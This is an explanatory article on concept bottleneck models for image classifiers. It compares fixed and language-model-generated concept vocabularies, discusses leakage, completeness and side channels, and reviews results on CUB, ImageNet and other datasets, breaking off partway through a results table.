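# Fixed and Open-Ended Concept Vocabularies in Interpretable Image Classifiers, and the Long-Tail Problem

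## How an image classifier can explain itself through a list of concepts

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a set of classes, such as species of birds. Most current classifiers are neural networks. The network turns the pixels into a long row of numbers called features, and a final layer multiplies the features by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for each class. The features have no names, so someone who looks at all 2,048 of them still can't tell why the network answered "cardinal".

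A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first scores an image on a list of concepts, which are properties a person can name or recognise, such as "red bill", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. The list is the model's concept vocabulary, and its explanations can use only these concepts. Researchers had built such classifiers for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, rebuilt the idea on deep networks and gave it its present name. The literature has grown quickly since. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, review more than 100 works, over 80% of which deal only with images, and identify deciding where the concepts should come from as one of the field's central difficulties.

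### From image to concepts, from concepts to class

Write x for the image and y for the predicted class. A function f maps the image to a row of concept scores, and a function h maps the scores to a class:

y = h(f(x))

*Explain via Any Concept* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) uses this notation. Koh and colleagues write the same chain as f(g(x)), with f applied second instead of first.

The function f is usually a large network whose internals are hard to interpret. It outputs one number per concept, the concept activation, which measures how strongly the concept is present in the image. The function h is usually linear, so each class has one weight per concept, and the class score is the weighted sum of the concept activations. A reader can therefore see exactly how a high activation for "red bill" led to "cardinal", but not how the pixels led to that activation.

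To illustrate the second step with invented numbers, suppose the vocabulary has three concepts and the model has to choose between a cardinal and a goldfinch. The photograph shows a goldfinch in low evening sun, and the warm light makes the score for "red bill" far too high.

| Concept | Score for this photo | Weight for cardinal | Weight for goldfinch |
|---|---|---|---|
| red bill | 0.9 | 3 | −2 |
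| yellow belly | 0.4 | −2 | 3 |
| striped wing | 0.7 | −1 | 1 |

The cardinal scores 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.7 = 1.2, and the goldfinch scores −2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.7 = 0.1. Softmax, the standard way to convert scores into probabilities, gives the cardinal 75%, so the model answers wrongly. The terms in these sums also explain the answer, and they trace the error to "red bill", which adds 2.7 to the cardinal's score and subtracts 1.8 from the goldfinch's, while the other two concepts favour the goldfinch.

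Now a birdwatcher sees in the photo that the bill is not red and sets that one score to 0. The cardinal's score drops to −1.5 and the goldfinch's rises to 1.9, which gives the goldfinch a probability of 97%. Koh and colleagues call this a test-time intervention. It needs no retraining, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so it corrects only this prediction, and the model may well make the same mistake on the next goldfinch photographed at sunset.

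### Whether corrections help in practice

Koh and colleagues tried interventions on a model that grades arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, as its concepts. They replaced the model's concept scores with the values that radiologists had recorded. Correcting two concepts cut the root-mean-square error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

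The gain on bird photographs was also substantial, but it took several corrections, partly because Koh and colleagues chose what to correct at random. They corrected related concepts together, since a person who can see the wing colour can settle "red wing" and "black wing" at once. In most of the bird models, h takes raw, unbounded scores, so 0 and 1 do not correspond to "absent" and "present". They instead used the 5th percentile of a concept's training scores for "absent" and the 95th for "present". They call the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and every bird of a species has the same concepts.

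Corrections can also fail. When the x-ray model's training put too little weight on getting the concepts right, replacing the predicted values with the true ones slightly raised the error, because the numbers in the layer no longer matched the concepts they were named after. Unfortunately, a linear h, the version people can read, also gained less from corrections than a small three-layer network did, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

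### Learning concepts from human labels

For f to learn "red bill", someone has to mark which training images show a red bill. Few image collections have such labels. Most of this research relies on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that Wah, Branson and colleagues present in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They took its 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. The attributes fall into 28 groups, and the group for belly colour has 15. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, labelled every image.

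The list came from birding practice, but crowdworkers rather than birders labeled the images. Koh and colleagues note that each annotation came from a single worker, and that one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous. They therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, all crows get that label. The vote removes a lot of noise but ignores differences between males and females, or young and old birds.

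"Concept Bottleneck Models" compares three ways of training the two steps, f (from image to concepts) and h (from concepts to class). In independent training, h is trained on the human concept labels and receives f's output only at test time. In sequential training, f is trained first and h is then trained on its scores. In joint training, both are trained together to minimise the class error plus λ times the concept error, where λ sets how much the concepts matter. On CUB, an ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the test images, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two about 24%. On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not increase the error, which was 0.418 for the joint and sequential models and 0.441 for the ordinary network.

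The difference between the two tasks probably comes partly from their concept lists. Radiologists use the listed findings to assign the arthritis grade, so the concepts nearly define the grade. Bird species have no such short definition in terms of the 112 visible attributes.

In one bird experiment, the bottleneck models clearly outperformed the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, then reshuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the images wrong, and the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong. Many species share a concept like "black wing", so it appears against many backgrounds during training and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

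Caltech, which hosts the CUB dataset, warns that its images overlap with ImageNet, the large photo collection on which most vision networks are first trained. Some networks may therefore have already been trained on CUB test images. This should affect absolute accuracies on CUB more than comparisons between models with the same initial training.

Koh and colleagues cut the list of attributes from 312 to 112 by dropping every attribute that, after the vote, remained in fewer than ten species. The dropped attributes belong to the long tail of a distribution in which a few concepts are very common and most are rare. For the same reason, they cut the x-ray list from 18 findings to 10, removing those absent from at least 95% of the training images. The rare findings had too few positive examples to learn from, and keeping them made the grades worse. Cysts were among the findings removed, so the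 finished model's explanations cannot include a cyst, even when one is plainly visible on the x-ray.

### Scoring any phrase with CLIP

Collecting labels for every concept is slow. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, a model that avoids this step by learning from 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both output vectors in the same space. Training compares every image with every text in a batch of N true pairs, raising the similarity of the true pairs and lowering that of the N² − N false ones.

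The measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated. After training, anyone can encode a phrase such as "yellow belly" instead of a caption, encode a photo, and use the cosine between the two vectors as a concept score. Radford and colleagues did this with class names, in phrases like "a photo of a [class name]", and reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

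*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) uses CLIP to build a CBM without images labelled with concepts. The text encoder turns a word such as "stripes" into a vector, and the model scores an image by how far its features extend along that vector. A linear function h then predicts the class from the concept scores. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 everyday classes, the model reached 60.0% accuracy with 527 phrases, against 52.0% with 170 concepts learned from labelled examples. The two lists also differ in length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of CLIP.

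Their uninterpretable baseline on the same features scored 70.1%. It was a linear probe, a linear classifier that learns the classes directly from a network's features, with no concepts in between. The distance between a CBM and the linear probe is the usual estimate of what the bottleneck costs. (Koh and colleagues use the phrase differently, for a linear model that predicts concepts from the features of an ordinary network.)

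CLIP returns a number for any phrase, but the number is not always useful. Radford and colleagues found CLIP weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph nodes and counting objects. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that it handles "red" and "thorns" well but is less reliable on specialised concepts such as the "blue whitish veil" that dermatologists look for in a skin lesion.

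### Sparse layers, completeness and leakage

With 5,000 phrases in the vocabulary, a linear h explains each class by a sum of 5,000 terms, too many for a person to read easily. A sparse final layer shortens the sum by setting most of the weights to exactly zero, usually through a training penalty on large weights. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) showed in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* that an ImageNet network can use about 20 features per class instead of 2,048, with a small loss of accuracy. To test whether this helps people predict the model's behaviour, they showed annotators visualisations of five features, with their weights, that the model used for an unnamed class, and asked which of three images the model would score highest for that class. Annotators were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, where guessing gives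 33%.

Those features had no names. When features are named, each score should also mean what its label says. Leakage violates this requirement because the concept scores carry class information that the concept's name does not describe. Suppose two species have equally red bills, but f gives one of them 0.91 for "red bill" and the other 0.94. Then h can learn to separate the species by that difference, and the explanation will attribute the prediction to the bill's redness. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A learned score leaks information about the class when it reveals more about the class than the true concept label does. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

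Training favors leakage most when the vocabulary has low completeness, the degree to which it contains the information needed to predict the class. If no concept on the list separates two species, the model must encode the difference some other way or lose accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga holds that incomplete lists are normal and that some leakage is then benign, which is a minority view.

### Where the list could come from

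Knab and colleagues distinguish the task of choosing and defining concepts from the task of connecting each concept to patterns in the images. Most methods choose and define the concepts first and then look for the patterns, while others find patterns first and name them afterwards.

Originally, experts wrote the list in terms that practitioners already use, so a radiologist can check and correct the scores without learning new vocabulary. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) instead ask a language model for the important features of each class, which avoids the expense of both experts and labels.

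Either way, the model normally has a fixed vocabulary, chosen before or during training, that can't be changed without retraining. Tan and colleagues object that users will wonder about concepts nobody thought of in advance. Their model has an open vocabulary, so a user can add, remove or replace concepts after training, and the model re-expresses its classifier in terms of the new concepts.

Another objection is that a list drawn up separately from the network may miss what the network has learned. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) argues that such lists can overlook variation in the data or contain concepts the image encoder can hardly tell apart, so it extracts the concepts from the encoder itself. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) uses no predefined list. A model that handles both images and text writes several captions for each image, a text classifier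 predicts the class from the captions alone, and the phrases that most affected its predictions become the concepts.

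## The case for a fixed list, and what a fixed list cannot explain

A list written in advance is easy to defend when people already agree on what to look for, as radiologists do when they grade arthritis.

### What a fixed list makes possible

With labels for every concept, anyone can measure how well a model detects each one, separately from how well it classifies. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the 112 bird attributes and found a mean AUC of about 98% for each. (AUC is the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it.) The same models classified the species correctly only about 70% of the time. Knab and colleagues point out that when a prediction is wrong, a developer can see whether the model misread a concept or gave it a bad weight. The check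 is only as reliable as the labels, and if another model produced them, it mainly measures agreement with that model.

Specialists can also compare the weights with what they know. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a skin-lesion classifier on eight concepts from dermatology. Blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks had large positive weights for malignancy, as the medical literature would suggest. The classifier's AUC was 0.947, against 0.963 for the original network. They say that it also matched the original on a second set of lesions, but its AUC there was 0.736, well below the original's 0.821.

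A person who disagrees with a weight can delete it, which changes every later prediction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested such edits with 30 machine-learning practitioners. Each practitioner saw nine models that had learned a misleading association, along with the ten concepts that counted most towards the affected class. In one model's training photos, for example, every keyboard appeared with a cat. Participants took about 34 seconds per model and removed three or four concepts. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Removing concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, and retraining on images from the test setting raised it to 82.4%. The concepts came from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, so the study is better evidence for short lists of readable weights than for having experts write the concepts.

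A shared list also makes models comparable. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, describe the list as a stable interface. A developer can swap in a better image encoder and keep the final layer, or feed in images from a different sensor, as long as each score keeps its meaning.

That proviso matters because a concept's score can change meaning even when its name doesn't. Post-hoc models often learn a concept from one image collection and apply it to another. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show that the resulting error is at most the error on the first collection plus a term for how different the two collections look. To estimate that term, they train a classifier to tell the collections apart. If the classifier does so easily, the concept scores may be unreliable on the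 new images, though an upper bound can't show that they are.

### When the deciding property is missing

All of this assumes that the list contains what the decision depends on. Suppose that, in some set of photographs, the only reliable difference between common terns and Arctic terns is the black tip of the common tern's bill. The list includes "red bill" and "black cap" but nothing about the tip, so the two species have identical concept labels. If f scores the concepts accurately, h receives the same input for both birds and gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. To do better, f must leak the bill tip into another score, such as "red bill", and the explanation then names the wrong property.

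Knab and colleagues state the underlying assumption formally: given the concepts, the image should contain no further information about the class.

Marcou and colleagues broke this assumption by shortening two concept lists, which reduced accuracy and caused leakage. They cut the bird list from 112 concepts to 22, and the list for AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, from 85 to 9. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly.

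| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 | Animals, 85 | Animals, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Linear layer on the true concept labels | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |
| CBM with yes-or-no concepts | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |

The yes-or-no CBM sends only zeros and ones to h, which leaves little room for leakage, and it lost more than 20 points on both tasks. The concept embedding model represents each concept as a vector and lost far less. On the animals it reached 91.9% with nine concepts, although a linear layer given the true values of all nine reaches only 76.2%. The extra accuracy must come from information that the nine names don't describe.

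The bird results are harder to interpret. The true values of the 22 attributes would still identify 84.9% of the birds, so much of the yes-or-no model's loss probably comes from detection errors that a longer list would have offset. The ordinary network doesn't use concepts, so its drop of almost four points must come from the training setup. Small differences between the bird models therefore mean little.

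### Three demands in one

Tan and colleagues object that users will ask about concepts nobody listed. This objection is part of a broader demand that a model should explain arbitrary inputs. That demand can mean at least three things, and a fixed list meets some of them much better than others.

A birder might ask whether the black bill tip counted towards "common tern". A fixed list cannot handle this new concept for known classes, because f has no output for the bill tip and h has no weight for it. CLIP could score the phrase quickly, but the score would not affect the prediction until someone fitted new weights.

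Images or classes from outside the training set are less of a problem. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar describe a person who has never seen a Tesla Model X but can pick one out as an SUV with a T logo, gull-wing doors and no exhaust pipes. A classifier can do the same if someone writes down which listed concepts the new class has. Researchers used attributes this way before deep learning became dominant. This method fails if the new class has the same concepts as an old one, or if f can't recognise the concepts in the new kind of image. Without a written description, h has no output for the new class and will assign its members to old ones.

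The third demand concerns a property peculiar to one image, such as oil on a single tern's feathers. A fixed list normally has no term for it. Because the bird labels are species-wide, f also never learns from them how one bird differs from others of its species. Adding "oiled feathers" to the list would not be enough, since one photograph is too little data to learn a weight from. In the goldfinch example, the evening light was such a property, and the explanation could include only the red bill.

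If the oil did not influence the prediction, an explanation of the prediction should leave it out, however striking it looks. If it did, it can only have done so by changing the scores of listed concepts, so the explanation will attribute the oil's effect to those concepts.

### Measuring completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned "how much does the list leave out?" into a number. They take a trained network and compute concept scores from its features. A small second network then learns to turn the scores back into features, and the original network's last layers classify the result. Let A_c be the best accuracy obtained in this way, A_n the original network's accuracy and A_r the accuracy of random guessing. Then

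completeness = (A_c − A_r) / (A_n − A_r)

The score is 0 if the concepts predict the class no better than guessing and 1 if they predict it as well as the original network does. If the linear probe is taken as the original network, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' two CIFAR-100 models score 0.74 (with 170 labelled concepts) and 0.85 (with 527 CLIP phrases). These scores probably understate completeness, because the models had a sparse linear final layer, whereas Yeh and colleagues allow a more flexible decoder.

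One missing concept can make all the others useless for prediction. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its m concepts are present, where each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows whether each of m − 1 concepts is present can still only guess the output, so those concepts have a completeness of 0, while all m together have a completeness of 1. A concept's value therefore depends on what else is on the list. To divide the credit, they use the Shapley value, which is the gain in completeness from adding a concept, averaged over every possible order of adding the concepts.

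Their score has two weaknesses. It compares accuracies, so a set of concepts can score 1 even if it leads to errors on different images from those the network gets wrong. It also doesn't measure whether the concepts are informative to a person. For a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness score of 0.97. Two consist mostly of negative phrases, one of strong praise and one mainly of remarks about plot, so they largely restate the answer. Schmalwasser and colleagues confirm that even random directions in the feature space can retain most of the information.

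Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, avoid the first weakness by comparing outputs directly. Their completeness error is the smallest average difference between the network's outputs and any outputs computed from the concepts. They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error measures how much the features rebuilt from the concepts differ from the originals. The fidelity error measures how much the network's output changes when it uses the rebuilt features, and L limits how fast the output can change as the features do. So if the concepts are enough to rebuild the features accurately, they are also enough to reproduce the predictions. The guarantee covers only the information in the concepts, so it would still hold if someone shuffled their names.

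### When an incomplete list still helps

An incomplete list can still beat the features it replaces if there are few training images. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar analyse a simplified case in which the true rule is linear in the features, the inputs spread evenly in all directions, and least squares fits the final layer. For d features, k concepts and n training examples, they relate the expected error with concepts, R_C, to the expected error on the raw features, R_b:

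R_C = [1 − n(d − k) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] R_b + n [1/d + (d − n) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] ε

Here ε is the squared size of the part of the true rule that no combination of the listed concepts can express, so it is another measure of incompleteness. If ε is zero, concepts always help, and a shorter list helps more. If ε is greater than zero, the penalty grows with the number of examples. In practice, a short list is better when data are scarce, and a longer list, or none, is better when they are plentiful.

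However, the formula does not describe least squares correctly. The proof replaces the pseudoinverse of a matrix product with the product of the pseudoinverses in reverse order, which is not generally valid for matrices of these shapes. With 512 features, a complete list of 50 concepts and 100 noiseless examples, the formula puts the error 18% below the baseline, but least squares would recover the rule exactly after only 50 examples. The advice still holds, and a complete list helps more than the theorem implies.

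A second theorem covers misleading cues, such as an indoor background in photographs of cats. The bias from a cue is proportional to the overlap between the cue's direction in feature space and the concept's direction, so a list without background concepts should give some protection against background cues.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar used the language model GPT-4 to propose concepts and CLIP to score them. They kept a concept only if its scores varied between images and it reduced the error on held-out data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they compared lists of 20, 30 and 50 concepts, using between 40 and 10,000 training images. Shorter lists did better with few images, and longer lists did better with many. On birds, food and textures, the concept model did better than a linear classifier on CLIP's features when there were fewer than ten images per class, but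 worse when there were many more.

The results under distribution shift, where test images differ systematically from training images, are more striking. After training on 750 CIFAR-10 images, the concept model correctly classified 78.8% of a set of ImageNet photographs, compared with 70.4% for the baseline. In another test, most of the cats in the training photos were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors. The concept model's advantage was largest where this imbalance was most extreme, but Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar had checked by hand that the list contained no concepts for the surroundings. Someone has to know which cue is misleading before they can leave it out, which is a good argument for involving experts.

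The concept model also scored higher on all 12 tests on objects in unfamiliar settings, usually by more than ten points. However, each test contained only one of the two classes. For example, one test of a model that separates dogs from cats contained only dogs on shelves. A model that tends to predict "dog" would score well on that test without being better at recognising dogs. The CIFAR-10 baseline may also be weak, since it apparently fits CLIP's 512 features by least squares without regularisation, which is unstable when the number of images is close to the number of features.

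### Letting information bypass the list

Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, consider a thorough list very hard to write, whether by hand or with a language model. One way out is a side channel, a second route by which information reaches the class without passing through the concepts. The hybrid post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues adds one as a correction:

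class scores = h(concept scores) + r(features)

They first train h as usual and freeze it. Then they train r, a linear layer on all the features, to reduce the remaining errors. With the 170 labelled concepts on CIFAR-100, accuracy rises from 52.0% to 68.0%, about two points below the linear probe.

The concept weights are the same as before, but they no longer determine the prediction on their own. For accuracy to rise by 16 points, the side channel must change the prediction on at least 16% of the images. For those images, the named concepts favour one class and the model returns another. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the side channel mostly changes predictions when the concept model is unsure, and that these changes correct mistakes. But users are also most likely to want a reason in those cases.

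A side channel can also preserve what a user tries to remove. In ten experiments where Yuksekgonul and colleagues knew which concept was misleading, deleting its weight and rescaling the others gained 9.3 points without the side channel and 5.8 with it. In the study with 30 participants, the gains were almost the same, at 9.9 points without it and 9.4 with it. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that adding a side channel slightly improved predictions but did not make correcting individual concepts noticeably more effective.

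Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose measuring a model's dependence on the side channel by replacing the channel's content with something unrelated to the image and counting how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on the side channel, and penalizing this dependence during training reduced it substantially. Debot and Marra also show that a readable final layer does not guarantee an interpretable prediction. If one unnamed number already encodes the class, a linear layer can show exactly how the model used that number without explaining the prediction. A linear layer may also need the side channel even when the concept list is complete, because it can't express rules such as "exactly one of these two concepts is present".

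The residual stochastic CBM of Marcou and colleagues tries to keep the extra accuracy without weakening corrections. Alongside the concepts it has, by default, 20 unnamed variables called residuals. For each image the model predicts a joint normal distribution over concepts and residuals, including how they vary together. When a user corrects a concept, the residuals move too. With one concept and one residual, the rule is

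new residual = old residual + (covariance / variance of the concept) × correction

If the variance is 2, the covariance is 1 and the user raises the concept's score by 4, the residual rises by 2. In the hybrid post-hoc CBM, the same correction would not change the side channel.

The training also penalizes misclassifying an image after all its concepts have been set to their true values, so the model cannot learn to ignore corrections. On the shortened lists, the model reached 68.2% accuracy for birds and 91.8% for animals, about 20 points or more above the yes-or-no CBM. Correcting all 22 bird concepts raised accuracy above 90%, compared with the 84.9% achievable from the true labels alone. When the side channel had 500 residuals, correcting concepts barely changed the accuracy without the penalty, but worked about as well as with 20 residuals when the penalty was included.

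The residuals still have no names, so the user has no words for their part in the decision. On the nine-concept animal task, they presumably supply most of the difference between 91.8% and the 76.2% available from the true labels. Marcou and colleagues suggest that the covariances could help identify what a residual encodes, but the same residuals related to the concepts differently in the two animal photographs they examined.

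## Concept lists written by language models

Side channels and residuals recover accuracy that a short list loses, but they give the user no new named concepts. A longer list would, but someone would have to write it and label the images with its concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring What Matters* that very few real-world datasets include concept labels. Almost every dataset has class names, however, and a language model can use them to write a list of phrases for CLIP to score.

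Yuksekgonul and colleagues had already taken phrases from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, but it contains little about bird species such as the groove-billed ani. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried ConceptNet lists in their own method, accuracy on the 200 bird species of CUB was 2.19%, compared with 74.31% using a list from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. On four datasets with more ordinary class names, accuracy was only 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points higher with GPT-3's lists.

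### How Label-free CBM works

In Label-free CBM, Oikarinen and colleagues use three GPT-3 prompts per class to list the features most important for recognising it, the things that usually surround it and the broader categories it belongs to. Each prompt includes two worked examples, which stay the same for every dataset. For "scuba diver", the features GPT-3 listed included "a wet suit", "flippers" and "a diving tank". They run every prompt twice, pool the answers and remove phrases that are too long, too close to a class name or nearly identical to one another. This left 4,505 concepts for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For the bird classes, they used only the prompt about important features and ended up with 211 concepts.

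The prompt about surroundings includes the background by design. Its example for the tench, a freshwater fish, lists a pond, a net and a rod. Such concepts can raise accuracy, but they also leave the classifier open to being misled by backgrounds, which Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar guarded against by leaving the surroundings off their list.

The next step needs a network that already extracts features from images, called the backbone. Oikarinen and colleagues add a layer to it with one unit per concept and train only this layer. CLIP first scores every training image against every concept. For each concept this gives a column of CLIP scores P, with one entry per image, and the concept's unit produces its own column q. They rescale both columns to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cube every entry and maximise the cosine similarity:

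similarity = (q³ · P³) / (‖q³‖ ‖P³‖)

Cubing gives most of the weight to images with extreme scores. A score three standard deviations above the mean becomes 27, while a score one standard deviation above it becomes 1. The unit for "flippers" therefore learns mostly from the images that CLIP scores highest for flippers. The backbone can be any image network, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues could use text concepts only if the backbone was CLIP. But the unit still learns to imitate CLIP, including its mistakes.

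Finally, they train a sparse linear layer with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. On ImageNet, 34,550 of the roughly 4.5 million weights are nonzero. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly. Places365 contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

| Dataset | Standard network | Standard network, sparse final layer | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80 | 82.96 | 86.40 |
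| CIFAR-100 | 70.10 | 58.34 | 65.13 |
| CUB | 76.70 | 75.96 | 74.31 |
| Places365 | 48.56 | 38.46 | 43.68 |
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.35 | 71.95 |

In 2023, this was the first CBM to work at the scale of ImageNet. Sparsity accounts for much of the remaining accuracy gap to the standard network. Without sparsity, the model reached 74.09% on ImageNet, closing about half the gap, and 48.25% on Places365, closing nearly all of it. But the last entry in its explanation for one photograph of a toy poodle was then the sum of 4,512 further concepts.

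These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because image encoders have improved. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger CLIP and only five concepts per prediction. Its accuracy on ImageNet is 81.9%, against 83.9% for a linear probe. On CUB the gap is still wide, at 75.0% against 84.5%.

Because each class had so few weights, Oikarinen and colleagues could correct some errors by editing the weights by hand. Their model had misclassified a hamper as a shopping basket, so they raised the weight of "made of rope or string" for hampers and lowered it for shopping baskets. Five such edits corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong.

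They also paid crowdworkers to look at the ten images that most strongly activated each ImageNet concept unit. Workers agreed that the concept's name fitted the images in 76.4% of ratings, compared with 65.2% for the standard network's neurons, which an automatic tool had named. This is a fairly easy test, because the top ten images show little about how a unit behaves on ordinary ones.

### LaBo and the value of prior knowledge

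*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) collects far more text. Its method, LaBo, puts each class name into five templates, such as "describe what the axolotl looks like", and gathers 500 GPT-3 sentences per class. A fine-tuned T5, a smaller language model, cuts the sentences into short phrases, so that "The hen is brown and has a white chest" yields "brown" and "white chest". A string match then removes class names, and a selection step picks a varied and informative subset. LaBo uses CLIP's scores directly instead of training concept units, and learns only the weights of the final layer.

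LaBo is most useful when there are few training images. After training on one image per class, it classified an average of 63.35% of test images correctly across 11 datasets, compared with 51.69% for the linear probe. With all the training images, the linear probe was slightly ahead, at 87.38% against 85.72%. LaBo's advantage with few images makes sense because Yang and colleagues start training with high weights between each class and the phrases GPT-3 wrote for it, so the classifier can use those phrases before it has learned from many images.

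With plenty of training images, the quality of the list hardly affects accuracy. Classifiers trained on the full ImageNet training set reached 83.96% accuracy with concepts from the smallest version of GPT-3, 83.97% with concepts from the largest, and 84.07% with sentences from Wikipedia. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a language model has written a good list.

### Describing a class without seeing it

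GPT-3 receives only the class name, not the images, so it can misinterpret what the name refers to. It described birds when prompted about the flower "bird of paradise", and Yang and colleagues had to adjust the prompt. Other misinterpretations remain in the lists. In ImageNet, "hot pot" is a dish, but *V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that LaBo's main concepts for it include "circular metal object with a handle on the side". Another method's list for the same class includes "a power cord".

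Even when a language model describes the right class, it may list facts that no photograph can show. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) examined the bird lists of three methods after filtering. Label-free CBM's list still included "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10", which is the hardness of diamond. LaBo's still included a phrase about being named after the painter Grandma Moses.

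CLIP also scores phrases that describe things a photograph cannot show, such as a bird's voice, and the final layer can give those scores weight. The explanation may then list the bird's voice as a reason for identifying its species from a photograph. CLIP probably associates such phrases with particular kinds of bird. If so, the scores help to predict the species, and a developer who checks only accuracy would have no reason to remove the phrases.

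He et al. also object to long phrases. For example, "small, sparrow-like bird with a streaked brown back" combines size, shape, pattern and colour. A user who sees a high score can't tell which of these the model detected, and can't correct the colour without also changing the score for the rest.

Yang and colleagues hired annotators, who found LaBo's concepts largely understandable, visual and factual. The annotators also found them more factual than concepts taken from WordNet (a dictionary-like database) or Wikipedia.

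### Comparing machine scores with human labels

Even when a phrase is well chosen, a classifier needs a way to decide which images show it. Debole and colleagues tested how well foundation models, which are large pretrained models such as CLIP, make this decision. They gave every classifier the human annotators' vocabulary, so their results concern the scores the models assign to images, not the lists that language models write.

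They used three datasets. Shapes3d contains computer-generated pictures of an object in a room, with 42 concepts for colours, sizes and shapes, and the task is to tell whether the object is a red pill. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict the person's recorded gender from 39 concepts such as "eyeglasses". The third dataset is CUB, with its usual 112 attributes.

Debole and colleagues compared five classifiers. An ordinary CBM learned from the human labels, while LaBo and Label-free CBM used CLIP's scores. VLG-CBM got its labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around the things named in a text. For the fifth, a simple baseline, they asked LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about images, whether each training image contained each concept.

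The machine's labels were checked against the human labels before any classifier was trained on the machine's labels. The table gives precision (the share of the machine's labels that were right), then recall (the share of the human labels that the machine found).

| Source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
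| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The models did worst on plain coloured shapes, and Debole and colleagues suspect this is because synthetic pictures are too unlike the models' training data. LLaVA's high precision on birds is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt begins by naming the class. LLaVA could therefore answer using information about the species learned in training, without detecting the feature in the photograph. The human bird labels apply to whole species, so such an answer would often count as correct.

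They then measured how well each classifier predicted the class and the concepts. In the next table, the first number is the class F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and the second is the AUC for the concepts.

| Classifier | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| LLaVA baseline | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
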